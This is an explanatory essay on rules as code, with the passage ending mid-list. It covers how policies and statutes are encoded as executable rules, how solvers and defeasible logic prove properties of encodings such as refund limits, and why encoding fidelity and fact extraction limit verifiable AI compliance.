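# Can rules-as-code translations of policy make AI compliance verifiable?

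## What rules as code is and what verifying compliance would take

Rules as code is the practice of writing laws, regulations or other policies as rules that a computer can execute, alongside the ordinary text or after it. For example, a council might publish its rates rebate as a formula anyone can run, or a company's payment software might check each refund against a coded version of the refund policy. An *encoding* is the executable version of a text, or the act of producing one. A *policy* can be any written set of rules that someone must follow, from a statute to the instructions a company gives an AI agent.

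Governments took up rules as code mainly to improve their services. According to *Rules as Code (RaC)*, from the Australian government's shared web platform, GovCMS, it gives citizens and businesses the same answer whether they ask a website, an app or a chatbot. A newer hope is that executable rules would let anyone check mechanically whether an AI system has complied with a policy. Whether this works depends on how well the code matches the policy text, what happens where the text is ambiguous, and how much work it takes to keep the code up to date.

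Few people in the field propose to encode everything. *Rules as code* (Wong, 2020), a guide from Singapore Management University, covers only fairly black-and-white legislation and regulation, such as a limit on the height of a house. It leaves out judge-made principles, such as the maxim that a person seeking fairness from a court must have acted fairly.

### Encoding an old law or drafting text and code together

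The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes two senses of "rules as code" in the summary of its 2020 work on the subject. In the literal sense, it is an output, a coded version of some rules, no matter who wrote it or when. Such versions are common, since businesses with compliance departments have people turning regulations into software, usually proprietary. In the more ambitious sense, it is a way of making rules in which a government drafts the text and the code together and publishes both.

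A programmer who encodes a statute ten years after its enactment has only the text and court interpretations to work from. If a clause is ambiguous, the programmer has to choose a meaning without the authority to do so, which makes the code harder to trust. A team that includes the drafters can rewrite the clause instead. The 2018 *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report*, from the New Zealand government's Service Innovation Lab, found that it is difficult to produce machine-consumable rules from legislation that wasn't written for that purpose.

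Joint drafting does not remove all doubt about what a law means. LT LawTech, a group of lawyers at La Trobe University in Australia, pointed out in comments on the OECD's work that many doubts arise from particular cases after a law has passed, and that better drafting can reduce these doubts but not eliminate them. In 2020, the OECD described the joint approach as the less tested of the two.

### Two meanings of AI compliance

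People use "AI compliance" for two different arrangements. In one, the AI system is the party that has to obey the rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI agents, which are systems that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. A register would tie every agent to an identified legal person, and software would evaluate each act, as it happens, against machine-readable legal instruments and the legislation in force at that moment. A test of this kind, applied before an action takes effect, is a *run-time check*. Access controls are not enough to show compliance, the paper argues, because current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

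In the other arrangement, the AI system is the judge, and it may be judging a bank, a factory or another AI system. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a language model turns each provision of a regulation into code, a verifier scores the candidate programs on five criteria (one is whether every new variable is necessary), and an executor works through the provisions as a decision tree to reach a finding. Because the system verifies its own code, a high score reflects its own standard of completeness and isn't checked against an outside reading of the regulation.

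An AI system can be the party bound by the rules or the judge of whether a party complied, and evidence about one arrangement does not carry over to the other. When the system is bound by the rules, ordinary software can do the checking, and many of the relevant facts are already in logs. If the system is judging, any mistakes it makes end up in the finding. A company that uses one language model to check another's transcripts for breaches combines both arrangements.

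### The three links in a compliance finding

Suppose a company tells its customer-service agent that refunds above €200 need a manager's approval, except for faulty goods. An encoding might read:

*breach if refund issued, and amount > 200, and not approved, and not faulty*

The *atoms* of an encoded rule are the smallest statements in it that can be true or false, such as "the manager approved the refund". A finding that the agent broke the policy depends on the encoded rule matching the policy text, the truth values of the atoms matching real events, and the verdict following from the rule and the atoms.

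Given a coded rule and the basic facts it depends on, software can guarantee that the verdict follows. If the refund was for €250, the manager did not approve it and the goods were not faulty, the rule yields a breach every time, on any computer. The program can also show the steps that led to the verdict. RegelRecht, an open-source engine whose code the Dutch government hosts at code.overheid.nl, takes a regulation and a set of inputs and returns a result with a full explanation trail.

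Even this guarantee assumes a correct engine. On 3 December 2026, RegelRecht's developers changed their engine so that when one article overrides the result of another, it takes the override from the version of the law in force on the date in question. An independently written second engine is a good test of such details. Colpaert (2026) reports in *About rule languages and interoperability* that his colleague Jos De Roo imported RegelRecht's public collection of encoded laws into his own reasoner, eyemind, and tested it on the original scenarios without reading the original code. Eyemind also passes all 81 examples with stated answers in the repository of Logical English, a restricted form of English that runs as a program. Errors in this link exist, but programmers can find and fix them by ordinary means.

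The quality of the link from text to rule is the encoding's *fidelity*, or how far it gives the result that the competent human interpreter, ultimately a court, would give. In the refund example, someone has to decide whether €200 includes the delivery charge and whether a manager can approve after the money has gone, because executing the rule correctly doesn't settle either question.

Real statutes have the same gaps in less visible places. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the rules that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise. A 2014 amendment introduced new size limits from 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. That provision is in the addenda, outside the main text. A program that encoded only the main text would have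 run without errors but given such a company the wrong status in March 2017.

Bae then compared his own encoding with 10,901 yearly statements of status that listed companies had made in their reports. Adding the one transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. He also used the statements to test his reading of a disputed point, that the law gives those companies no further three-year grace period after March 2018. The statements matched his reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings give different answers. This is better evidence than most encodings have, because the usual practice is to grade a program against answers from someone who read the same law, and a program can score well just by sharing the grader's reading. However, the statements only show what companies did, and a court could still reject Bae's reading.

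Official certification does not replace this kind of test. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of Italian electoral law, describes an electronic vote count in New South Wales in its literature review. The legislation was ambiguous about which transfer of votes counts as the "last" when several candidates win seats at the same count, and the official specification contradicted itself. The certified software followed the defective reading and changed the result of a council election.

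The link from events to atoms, or *fact extraction*, also needs judgement. Examples include deciding whether the manager approved the refund by writing "should be fine" in a chat window, and whether the kettle is faulty when the customer reports that it is. The encoding has a field for each answer but cannot determine what the answer is. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) says compliance automation suits regulations that need no human interpretation and no external measurement, which are the cases where the links from text and from events are both easy.

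An encoder can shift the difficulty from one of these links to the other. Suppose the policy also requires the agent to answer complaints "promptly". The encoder can write "within 48 hours", which makes the atom trivial to establish, so the whole risk is that the encoder has misjudged what "promptly" means. Or the encoder can make "the agent answered promptly" an atom, which is faithful to the policy but leaves whoever decides whether the atom is true to judge what counts as prompt.

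Sometimes the judgement changes over time. German hospitals must perform certain procedures a minimum number of times, and insurers can refuse a hospital that falls short if they have "justified substantial doubts". Across the four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of hospitals below the threshold that were still entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64%. He thinks rules as code should stop at such evaluative standards. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2026)* similarly treats tax, financial regulation and data protection as tractable but not constitutional interpretation, and it treats some vagueness as deliberate.

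Errors in encoding and fact extraction compound. If the encoding is right in 95 cases out of 100, extraction gets every relevant fact right in 95 out of 100, and the errors are independent, both are right in only about 90 cases. Even a flawless engine cannot correct the errors in the other ten, though a few of those verdicts may be right by chance.

### What an outsider needs to re-run a finding

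A compliance finding is *verifiable* when an outsider can re-run it from the stated rules and facts and get the same result. A verifiable finding can still be wrong, because the rules may misread the policy or the stated facts may be false, but the outsider can see which reading and which facts to dispute.

To do this, the outsider needs the rule that decided the case, which is often not public even when the statute is. Anne Schuth and Eelco Hotting of the Dutch Digital Service, whose proposal Colpaert describes, observe that the operative rule is in databases, spreadsheets and bespoke software. They want agencies to publish it as an executable specification, article by article, and to decide cases with that same specification. The second condition matters more, because if an agency published an encoding but kept using its old system to decide cases, outsiders would be checking the wrong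 program.

Wong ranks systems by how separate and how open their rules are. At the lowest level, programmers have scattered the rules through an application's code. At a higher level, an agency offers a public interface that answers queries, and above that, it publishes the rules in a standard format that anyone can run. Only published rules let an outsider reproduce a finding independently, because a query to the agency's server still relies on the agency's own system. According to *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, relatively few public repositories of reusable compliance rules exist.

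The outsider also needs the version of the rules that applied at the time, as the Korean case shows, along with any transitional provisions. GovCMS recommends date-bounded, version-controlled rules for this reason.

The outsider also needs the atoms and the document or log entry behind each one. If a language model assigned the atoms' values, the record has to include those values, since running the model again may produce different ones. Much of this material is private. The person who received the decision can usually see it, and an auditor may have a right to, but the public mostly cannot. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* identifies privacy-preserving compliance as one of two gaps that limit automated systems.

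Finally, someone has to be responsible for the interpretation, so that an outsider who re-runs a finding and disagrees with the encoder's reading has a person to raise it with. According to Colpaert, policy officers, lawyers, analysts and developers currently each do part of the work of interpreting a statute, and nobody signs off on the rule that the software runs. He expects the organisational change needed to fix this to be much harder than choosing a file format.

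### From the British Nationality Act to Law as Code

People have been translating statutes into executable code for about forty years. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated much of the 1981 Act into rules for the logic language Prolog, and users supplied the facts. The phrase "rules as code" came much later, from the New Zealand team that tried the method on two existing laws for the 2018 Better Rules report.

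The OECD gave the idea international standing with *Cracking the Code*. In it, Mohun and Roberts (2020) proposed that governments create an official machine-consumable version of some of their rules as part of rulemaking, so that companies and agencies would not each have to translate the same text. They asked that such projects be traceable and open to appeal. They acknowledged that little had been tried and knew of no large-scale use within a government. They left open what legal status the coded version would have, who would govern its versions, and how to find and correct its errors.

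In July 2026 the OECD returned to the subject with a public consultation on "Law as Code", initiated by SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency. The consultation will map existing initiatives, develop common principles and then build a shared framework for international harmonisation, according to SPRIND's *Law as Code*. Austria's parliament was scheduled to vote on 15 October 2026 on asking the government to report on publishing laws as both text and code, according to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026).

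The OECD's use of the new term is narrower than "rules as code". It means machine-executable representations of the law in force, which the state authorises, links to the underlying texts and provides as shared public infrastructure. Public authorities, courts, businesses and AI systems could all use them. The legal text remains binding. The encoding would not change the law, affect its interpretation or decide individual cases, and it would show which elements are discretionary rather than convert them into fixed rules without notice.

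On this plan, the state would provide one official translation of legal text into rules, and whoever applies the law would determine the facts of each case. The OECD expects this to eliminate the gap between legal text and practical application. That seems too strong, because somebody still has to translate the text, though only once instead of hundreds of times, and a mistake in the official version would spread to everyone who relies on it. An encoding that courts and agencies share also seems bound to affect interpretation. SPRIND goes further on this point, describing Law as Code as the option in which the state determines "with binding effect" how people and machines are to understand and apply the law digitally.

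The OECD gives two reasons why AI makes rules as code urgent. First, as AI systems become able to perform state tasks, translating law into software becomes a question of whether governments keep control of the legal logic behind their own actions, rather than one of efficiency. Second, AI may make it possible to produce and maintain encodings at a scale that was difficult before. If so, a language model may well write the rules that another AI system later has to obey, and someone other than the model would have to check that those rules are faithful to the law.

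## What can be proved about an encoded rule

Once a policy is executable, software can apply it to individual cases and also prove what it will do in every possible case. For example, before an AI agent handles any requests, software can prove that no refund under the rules can exceed a set limit. These proofs require a logic that can handle exceptions, which are common in statutes and company policies, and a *solver*, a program that determines whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions and returns one if it exists.

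Suppose a shop's AI agent works under a policy like the one above, with three rules: it may give refunds, it may not give refunds over $200, and it may give any refund that a manager has approved. Taken literally, the first two rules contradict each other whenever a customer wants $250 back. Human readers hardly notice, because they treat the limit as an exception to the general permission and a manager's approval as an exception to the limit. An encoding has to state which rules override which.

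### Defeasible deontic logic

Logicians designed defeasible deontic logic for rules of this kind. It deals with obligations and permissions ("deontic") and lets a stronger rule override a conclusion ("defeasible"). *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) explains the logic's rules to lawyers as IF…THEN statements, with the conditions in the IF part and the legal effect in the THEN part. The refund example follows the version of the logic in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012).

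An encoding in this logic starts from *facts*, the atomic statements that hold in the case at hand, such as "the customer requested a refund". *Strict rules* express definitions, and their conclusions always follow when their conditions are met. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "a sale is a contract". The conclusion of a *defeasible rule* holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. A *defeater* can block another rule's conclusion but never establishes one of its own. A *priority relation* lists which rule wins when two rules with opposite conclusions both apply. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) notes that only conflicting rules need to be ranked.

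The shop's policy needs three defeasible rules and two priorities:

- r1: requested ⇒ P(refund)
- r2: over 200 ⇒ O(not refund)
- r3: approved ⇒ P(refund)
- r3 > r2, and r2 > r1

P marks a permission and O an obligation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so r2 forbids the refund.

A rule *applies* when all its conditions hold, and the logic discards it when at least one fails. A refund is provably forbidden when some rule for O(not refund) applies and every applicable opposing rule loses to a stronger applicable one. In this case, only an obligation rule can defeat an opposing permission, because a permission cannot reinstate an obligation. A refund is provably permitted when some permission rule applies and every applicable prohibition loses to a stronger applicable rule in favour of the refund. The facts can also include either verdict directly, which rules out its opposite.

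A $250 refund requested without approval gives the facts "requested" and "over 200", so the prohibition r2 applies. Rules r1 and r3 conflict with r2, but r3 doesn't apply because "approved" is not among the facts, and r2 overrides r1. The refund is therefore forbidden. The opposite can't be proved, because only r3 overrides r2.

If the manager has approved the refund, "approved" is added to the facts and all three rules apply. Rule r3 now overrides the prohibition r2, so the refund is permitted. The prohibition can't be proved, because no rule overrides r3.

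The priorities affect the result as much as the rules do. If the encoder forgets to write r2 > r1, both rules apply to a $250 refund without approval, and neither overrides the other. Because the logic is sceptical, it proves neither the prohibition nor the permission. Governatori and colleagues distinguish a *strong* permission, which an explicit rule grants, from a *weak* one, which exists whenever the opposite prohibition cannot be proved. Without the priority, the $250 refund has only a weak permission. Software that blocks only refunds proved to be forbidden would pay it, while software that requires a strong permission would not.

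The same distinction would arise if r3 were a defeater, so that a manager's approval only suspended the limit. The approved $250 refund would still be strongly permitted, because r1 would permit it once r3 had blocked r2. Without r1, it would be only weakly permitted.

The logic can also express what someone must do after breaking a rule. The shop could extend r2 so that an agent that pays out a forbidden refund must report it to the manager the same day. If a single rule contains both duties in sequence, an agent that pays and then reports has complied, though to a lower degree. If the encoder writes two separate rules, the same agent has broken the first one and the case as a whole is non-compliant. Governatori and colleagues give the example of an invoice that a customer must pay within seven days, or else with 5% interest, or else with 10%. They think a customer who pays the 10% should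 still count as compliant from a legal perspective. The logic accepts either form, so the encoder has to decide what the contract means.

Real statutes have the same structure as the refund policy. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act forbids credit activities without a licence and sets penalties for them. Governatori and colleagues encode it as a prohibition, followed by the penalty, and a stronger rule that permits licence holders to engage in these activities.

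They also prove two general results. The time needed to compute every conclusion grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. And no act can come out both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the priorities contain no circle and the facts do not already contradict each other. This second result does not show that the policy is consistent, because a real contradiction in the policy produces no verdict, and someone has to look for the missing verdict to find it.

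### Plain if-then code

A programmer could skip all this and write one line:

*if amount > 200 and not approved, refuse; otherwise, pay*

The one-line version gives the same verdict as the three rules in every case, but it is harder to check and change. Its priorities are implicit in the order and nesting of the conditions, and the word "otherwise" permits everything the programmer did not think of. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar* that it is easy to drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly in such code, and that mistakes of this type account for four of the 25 top software security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor also has to read the application's code to find out what the policy is. With separate rules, a new exception means adding one rule and one priority, and the old rules stay as they were.

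Languages made for law fall in between. For example, Catala, a programming language for tax law with a verified compilation step, has built-in support for general rules and exceptions.

### Asking a solver about every refund

The derivations above settled two cases. The shop's owner would rather know whether *any* refund over $200 can go through without approval. A solver can answer this, but most solvers use ordinary logic, which has no built-in way for one rule to override another, so the rules must first be rewritten without priorities.

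*Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to remove priorities between rules. The method adds to each rule the condition that no rule that beats it applies. The limit r2 loses to r3, so it becomes "if the amount is over 200 and the manager has not approved, the refund is forbidden". The general permission r1 loses to r2 in its new form, so it becomes "if the amount is at most 200 or the manager has approved, the refund is permitted". Nothing beats r3, so it stays the same.

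The conversion requires an order among the rules, so it also catches circular priorities. Lim and colleagues invented a country where cars may drive at 90 km/h on workdays and 130 on highways, and sports cars at 320 on highways. In their first version, the highway rule overrode the workday rule, the workday rule overrode the sports-car rule, and the sports-car rule overrode the highway rule. No order satisfies all three priorities, so the procedure stopped. The conversion can produce very long conditions when rules have many exceptions.

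The rules now give ways a refund can be permitted, but they do not state that these are the only ways. A solver could therefore return a $250 refund that counts as permitted even though no rule permits it. To prevent this, Lim and colleagues add what they call an inversion formula, which here reads "if a refund is permitted, then the amount is at most 200 or the manager has approved". In their speed-limit example, the solver cannot prove that each car has a single speed limit on a given day and road until they add one.

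The owner's question then consists of these conditions, which the solver must try to satisfy together:

- the amount is over 200
- the manager has not approved
- the refund is permitted
- if a refund is permitted, then the amount is at most 200 or the manager has approved

Since the refund is permitted, the last condition requires either an approval or an amount of at most 200. The refund has no approval and is over 200, so the conditions contradict each other. The solver reports that they are *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no such case exists.

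*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains how solvers that handle numbers as well as true-or-false atoms divide this work between two parts. One part treats "the amount is over 200" as an atom, ignoring its arithmetic, and searches for a consistent combination of true and false values. The other part checks the arithmetic. When the search produces a combination that no number can satisfy, the arithmetic part adds a clause that excludes it, and the search continues until it finds a case or runs out of combinations.

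The answer "no such case" is a proof about all refunds because the amount stayed unknown throughout, so the contradiction holds for every amount. Testing refunds of $201, $250 and $1,000 would give evidence about only those three amounts. Course slides from the University of Washington state the general principle that a formula is true in all cases exactly when its negation is true in none. To prove that every permitted refund over $200 has an approval, one asks for a permitted refund over $200 without an approval and shows that none exists.

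The reliability of a solver's answer depends on the type of rule. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the methods in the widely used solver Z3 are sound for linear arithmetic without statements about "all" or "some" objects, so a formula that Z3 reports as unsatisfiable is unsatisfiable. With richer rules, a solver may return "unknown". A bug in the solver's code could also make its answer wrong. For others to check an answer without trusting the solver, the solver must produce a certificate. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* stresses that this certificate must justify the preliminary rewriting of the formulas as well as the search.

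Some designers restrict the rule language so that the solver always reaches an answer. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for deciding who may do what in a computer system, omits general loops partly for this reason. Cutler and colleagues report that translating and solving a question about their example policies takes 75 milliseconds on average. AWS now uses Cedar to control AI agents. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes refund limits among its examples and describes a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that checks each request against the rules at run time.

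Cedar has no priority relation. It denies every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The shop could not write r3 as a permission that overrides the limit. It would have to put the approval inside the limit, forbidding refunds over $200 unless a manager has approved them. This fixed order makes circular priorities impossible, but whoever writes each prohibition has to know all its exceptions.

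### Adding an exception for faulty goods

Suppose the shop now decides that customers with faulty goods should get their money back without waiting for a manager. The encoder adds a rule and a priority:

- r4: faulty ⇒ P(refund)
- r4 > r2

After the same conversion, a refund is permitted if the amount is at most 200, or the manager has approved, or the goods are faulty. When the owner repeats the question about refunds over $200 without approval, the solver finds the conditions satisfiable and returns a case such as this one:

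*amount = 201, approved = false, faulty = true*

This is a *counterexample* to the property that held before. It does not show whether the rule or the property is wrong. If the owner meant the exception, the property needs rewording to forbid refunds over $200 without approval *unless the goods are faulty*, and the solver confirms this version. But if the owner asked for a counterexample over $10,000, the solver would return one, since r4 has no upper limit. The shop may never have considered whether an AI agent should instantly refund a customer for a faulty $10,000 watch.

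The four rules should now agree with the single line from the previous section, under which the agent commits a breach if it issues a refund over the limit with neither approval nor a fault. A solver can also check this by searching for a refund that only one version forbids, and it finds none. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same test for two sets of access rules, where an unsatisfiable result guarantees that both authorise exactly the same requests.

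Comparing versions of a rule is perhaps the most practical use of a solver, because people often misjudge what an edit does. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent may grant bulk discounts on 50 items or more, except on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, now gets the discount. The analysis tool labels the change "more permissive" before it takes effect.

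### Contradictions, gaps and reasons

People who encode a policy will usually want to know whether its rules ever contradict each other. For the refund policy, the solver finds no case that is both permitted and forbidden. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) applies the same check to eight rules for judging chatbot answers. A language model records ten attributes of a request and a response, such as the topic and whether the response is a refusal, and the rules turn these into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". The solver compared all 25 pairs of rules with different verdicts and found no combination of attributes under which both rules in a pair apply.

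When rules conflict, the result depends on the formalism. Defeasible logic reaches no conclusion, while in Cedar the prohibition takes precedence. Answer set programming, which Lim and colleagues also tried, can return several outcomes. In their example, a rich man must buy a Rolls-Royce, must buy a Mercedes and may spend only enough for one. Their program returned two valid results, one for each car.

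Contradictions are most dangerous in ordinary logic, because they make everything provable. Suppose an encoder omits the priorities and writes that every refund is permitted, every refund over $200 is forbidden, and no refund is both. No refund over $200 can then exist in the encoding. If the owner asks whether one can go through without approval, the solver finds no such case, and the broken encoding appears to pass. The owner can catch this by first checking whether any refund over $200 is possible. Lyu and Rahmani ran this type of check, confirming that each of their rules applies to at least one combination of attributes. AWS's tool similarly flags a refund rule that says "and" instead of "or" and so requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.

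None of these checks works on a policy that exists only as prose, so researchers have tried using language models to check those. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) searched 405 rules drawn from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. It found 13 candidate conflicts, and people confirmed five of them. In one, the assistant must obey local law and must also tell users when it omits something for legal reasons, yet a local law might require the omission and forbid mentioning it. Both rules have the same authority, so neither overrides the other. This method may have missed other conflicts. A solver can prove that no conflicts remain, but only among rules that someone has already encoded.

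An encoding can also have gaps, cases that no rule covers. The refund policy has none, because r1 covers every request. If the encoder deleted r1, no rule would cover a $50 refund without approval, and the solver would return that refund as an example of a gap. Lyu and Rahmani's attributes allow 5,120 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. Their rules cover all but 476 (about 9%), and the system abstains in those cases. Gaps came up less often in practice, since only five of the 481 pairs of responses included one that no rule covered. After a program finds a gap, someone has to decide what the policy means there.

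Finally, each verdict comes with an explanation trail like RegelRecht's. For the unapproved $250 refund, the trail shows that r2 applied because the amount was over $200, r2 overrode r1, and r3 did not apply because there was no approval. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) gives an example under the EU's data protection law, in which a bank keeps using a customer's data for marketing after the customer has withdrawn consent. The program draws a diagram that marks each condition and exception as met or failed and ends with the verdict that the processing is unlawful. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 of their training labels from the stored attributes and rules, without calling the language model again.

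### What every proof assumes

All these proofs are about the encoded rule. A compliance finding also requires that the rule match the policy text and that the rule's atoms (its basic true-or-false statements) correctly describe events, and the proofs establish neither.

The solver has no access to the policy text. If the policy meant $200 per customer per month and the encoder wrote $200 per refund, every proof above would still hold. Witt and colleagues separate "technical validation", which checks that the code follows the conventions of its language, from "legal alignment", which concerns whether the code is faithful to the statute. They add that neither can resolve some difficulties in advance, such as uncertainty about the facts of future cases.

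Another risk is that someone adjusts the encoding to produce the expected answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) encodes financial statutes and the facts of a regulatory case, and treats an unsatisfiable result as confirmation that the facts violate the law. If the solver finds no contradiction where a violation is expected, the system rewrites the constraints until the solver finds one. The final result is a valid proof about the rewritten constraints, but it is poor evidence about the law because any other outcome would have led to another rewrite.

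Lyu and Rahmani measured how often the atoms were wrong by comparing the language model's reading of 200 requests with the most common answer among six human raters. Where the model gave a usable answer, it matched the raters every time on whether a request had a fictional framing, but only 76% of the time on whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. In all 43 errors on that question, the model labeled a request as asking for instructions when the raters did not. Since the rules treat such requests on sensitive topics more strictly, even a consistent and fully checked rule set will apply the strict rule to people who did not ask for instructions. When Lyu and Rahmani had a different language model read the requests, 46 of the 465 labels reversed, though the rules had not changed.

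In the refund example, much depends on who supplies each atom. The amount is fairly safe, because the checkpoint can test the same figure that the payment tool pays out. "Approved" can come from the manager's login. But if the agent decides whether the goods are faulty, a customer who persuades it that a working television is broken gets the refund, whatever its price, and the record will show that the agent followed the rules. AWS makes a similar distinction between a customer's membership tier, which comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, and the order details, which the model fills in.

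## Why a text allows more than one encoding

A solver proves things about the rule that the encoder wrote, and two careful encoders can write different rules from the same sentence. Suppose a council offers free school transport to "pupils who are under 12 or disabled and live in the district". One encoder groups the words like this:

*(under 12 or disabled) and lives in the district*

Another groups them like this:

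*under 12 or (disabled and lives in the district)*

Each rule has the same three atoms, so there are eight possible combinations of facts:

| Under 12 | Disabled | Lives in the district | "(under 12 or disabled) and district" | "under 12 or (disabled and district)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | free | free |
| yes | no | yes | free | free |
| no | yes | yes | free | free |
| no | no | yes | not free | not free |
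| yes | yes | no | **not free** | **free** |
| yes | no | no | **not free** | **free** |
| no | yes | no | not free | not free |
| no | no | no | not free | not free |

The two rules differ only for pupils under 12 who live outside the district. Testing the software on a few local children would not reveal the difference. A solver would find it at once, but only if somebody had thought to write both rules.

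Most people would probably choose the first grouping, since a council has little reason to pay for children from elsewhere. But most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or" unless brackets indicate otherwise, so a programmer who copies the words into code in their original order gets the second grouping without choosing it.

This is *syntactic ambiguity*, where the words may be clear but the way they fit together is not. The American legal scholar Layman Allen studied it from the 1950s onwards, and used the word "unless" as one of his examples. Suppose the council adds that pupils travel free unless they live within a mile of the school. This certainly means that pupils who live further away travel free. It may also mean that pupils who live nearer do not, or it may leave them to another rule.

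If a provision contains N conditional statements and each could work in one direction or both, it has 2^N readings. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts that Allen found eight readings of section 65 of the US Uniform Sales Act, which covers when a seller may cancel a sale. Courts tend to adopt only one of them, because other sections of the statute support it. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) relays a larger count from Kevin Ashley, a scholar of AI and law, who drew on a study by Allen and a colleague to report 48 readings of a two-sentence provision. Some of the 48 are much weaker than others, so the number overstates how much a lawyer would dispute, but a program still has to implement one of them.

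### The British Nationality Act program

Other disagreements come from what the words refer to, and Sergot and colleagues encountered most of them in their 1986 program. They chose the British Nationality Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet when they began in the summer of 1983. In two months a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages without expert legal help. The full encoding has about 500 rules.

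Some conditions in the Act are vague, such as "being a good character" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". The team assumed that such conditions were met and included them in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They could instead have used rules of thumb from past cases to define good character as something concrete, such as a clean criminal record. Peter would then get a definite answer instead of a conditional one.

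In special circumstances, the Act also lets the Secretary of State treat a period of twelve months as if it were six years. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and a second for the longer period, which applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should.

Cross-references caused more work. Under section 1, a child born in the UK is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. But section 50 makes a man the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate later, when the parents marry. Whether a man counts as a parent therefore depends on the date, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Other references lead outside the Act. One route to citizenship requires a right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, and the team left that question to an outside expert or another program.

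The Act's hardest provision to encode presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog, the language of the program, normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of the intended result.

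Sergot and colleagues fixed this by having the program check the parents' status only after someone had identified both of them. But if someone identifies the parents later and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its earlier conclusion. The team found no provision in the Act for that case, so an encoder would have to decide whether the child loses citizenship and from what date.

Prolog's treatment of unproven statements would cause the same trouble with inclusive lists. Suppose the council's policy states that disabilities "include" impaired sight, hearing and mobility. A pupil with epilepsy may qualify, because "include" leaves the list open. An encoder who writes three atoms joined by "or" closes the list and excludes this pupil. Another encoder might add a fourth atom, "has some other disability", and leave someone to judge whether it applies.

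Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity in the Act than they had expected, and they could usually identify the intended meaning "with little difficulty". This is weak evidence that the Act was clear, because one person did most of the translating and nobody produced an independent version for comparison. The team also made some choices that the text did not settle. For instance, the Act does not state when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The team thought it implied the day of birth, but chose the day the baby was found because the exact day of birth would be unknown.

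They acknowledged that an encoding is like the axioms of a mathematical theory, because one can rigorously derive theorems from axioms but cannot rigorously justify the axioms themselves. They expected encoders to find the right axioms by trial and error.

### Plain reading and the courts

Burdon and colleagues object that the 1986 team treated ambiguities as problems of logic when they were questions of how to interpret a statute. Many later projects have likewise assumed that an encoder can take precise rules at their plain meaning. Since the 1998 case *Project Blue Sky*, however, Australian courts have read each provision in its context, which includes the purpose of the statute, and courts elsewhere share much of this approach. A literal encoding may therefore match the words of a provision but give a different result than a court would.

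The criticism is somewhat unfair to Sergot and colleagues, who rejected the literal result for abandoned babies because it defeated the section's purpose. The weakness of their program is that they decided what that purpose was themselves, without a lawyer to consult or a court to correct them.

Philip Leith, then a doctoral student in computer science, attacked the program soon after it appeared. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), he recalls arguing that judges interpret legislation in a social context, which the formal version leaves out. He blames lawyers as well as programmers, saying that British law schools of the time taught a simple, rule-centred view of law that suited rule-based software. Leith was a participant in a bitter dispute, and his claim that such systems were little better than checklists goes further than his evidence supports. But he points out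 that outsiders tested very few of the early systems.

COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewed Sergot and colleagues' program in 2022 and made the narrower objection that it asks its user to decide the vague conditions, when only a court or tribunal can decide them with authority. A user who is sure of his good character will get a definite answer that may be wrong.

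### Maps and translations

Some researchers have tried to classify the choices that encoders make. According to Research Features' *Digital distortions arising when encoding regulation*, Anna Huggins, Alice Witt and Mark Burdon of Queensland University of Technology compare an encoding to a map, which has to distort the land in order to represent it. They take the comparison from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, and describe four kinds of distortion:

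- *Scale* is the choice of which documents and institutions to include, such as whether to encode a regulator's guidance along with the statute.
- *Projection* is the conflict between the logic of computers and the way lawyers interpret rules.
- *Symbolisation* is the effect of the coding language, which brings out some features of a rule and hides others.
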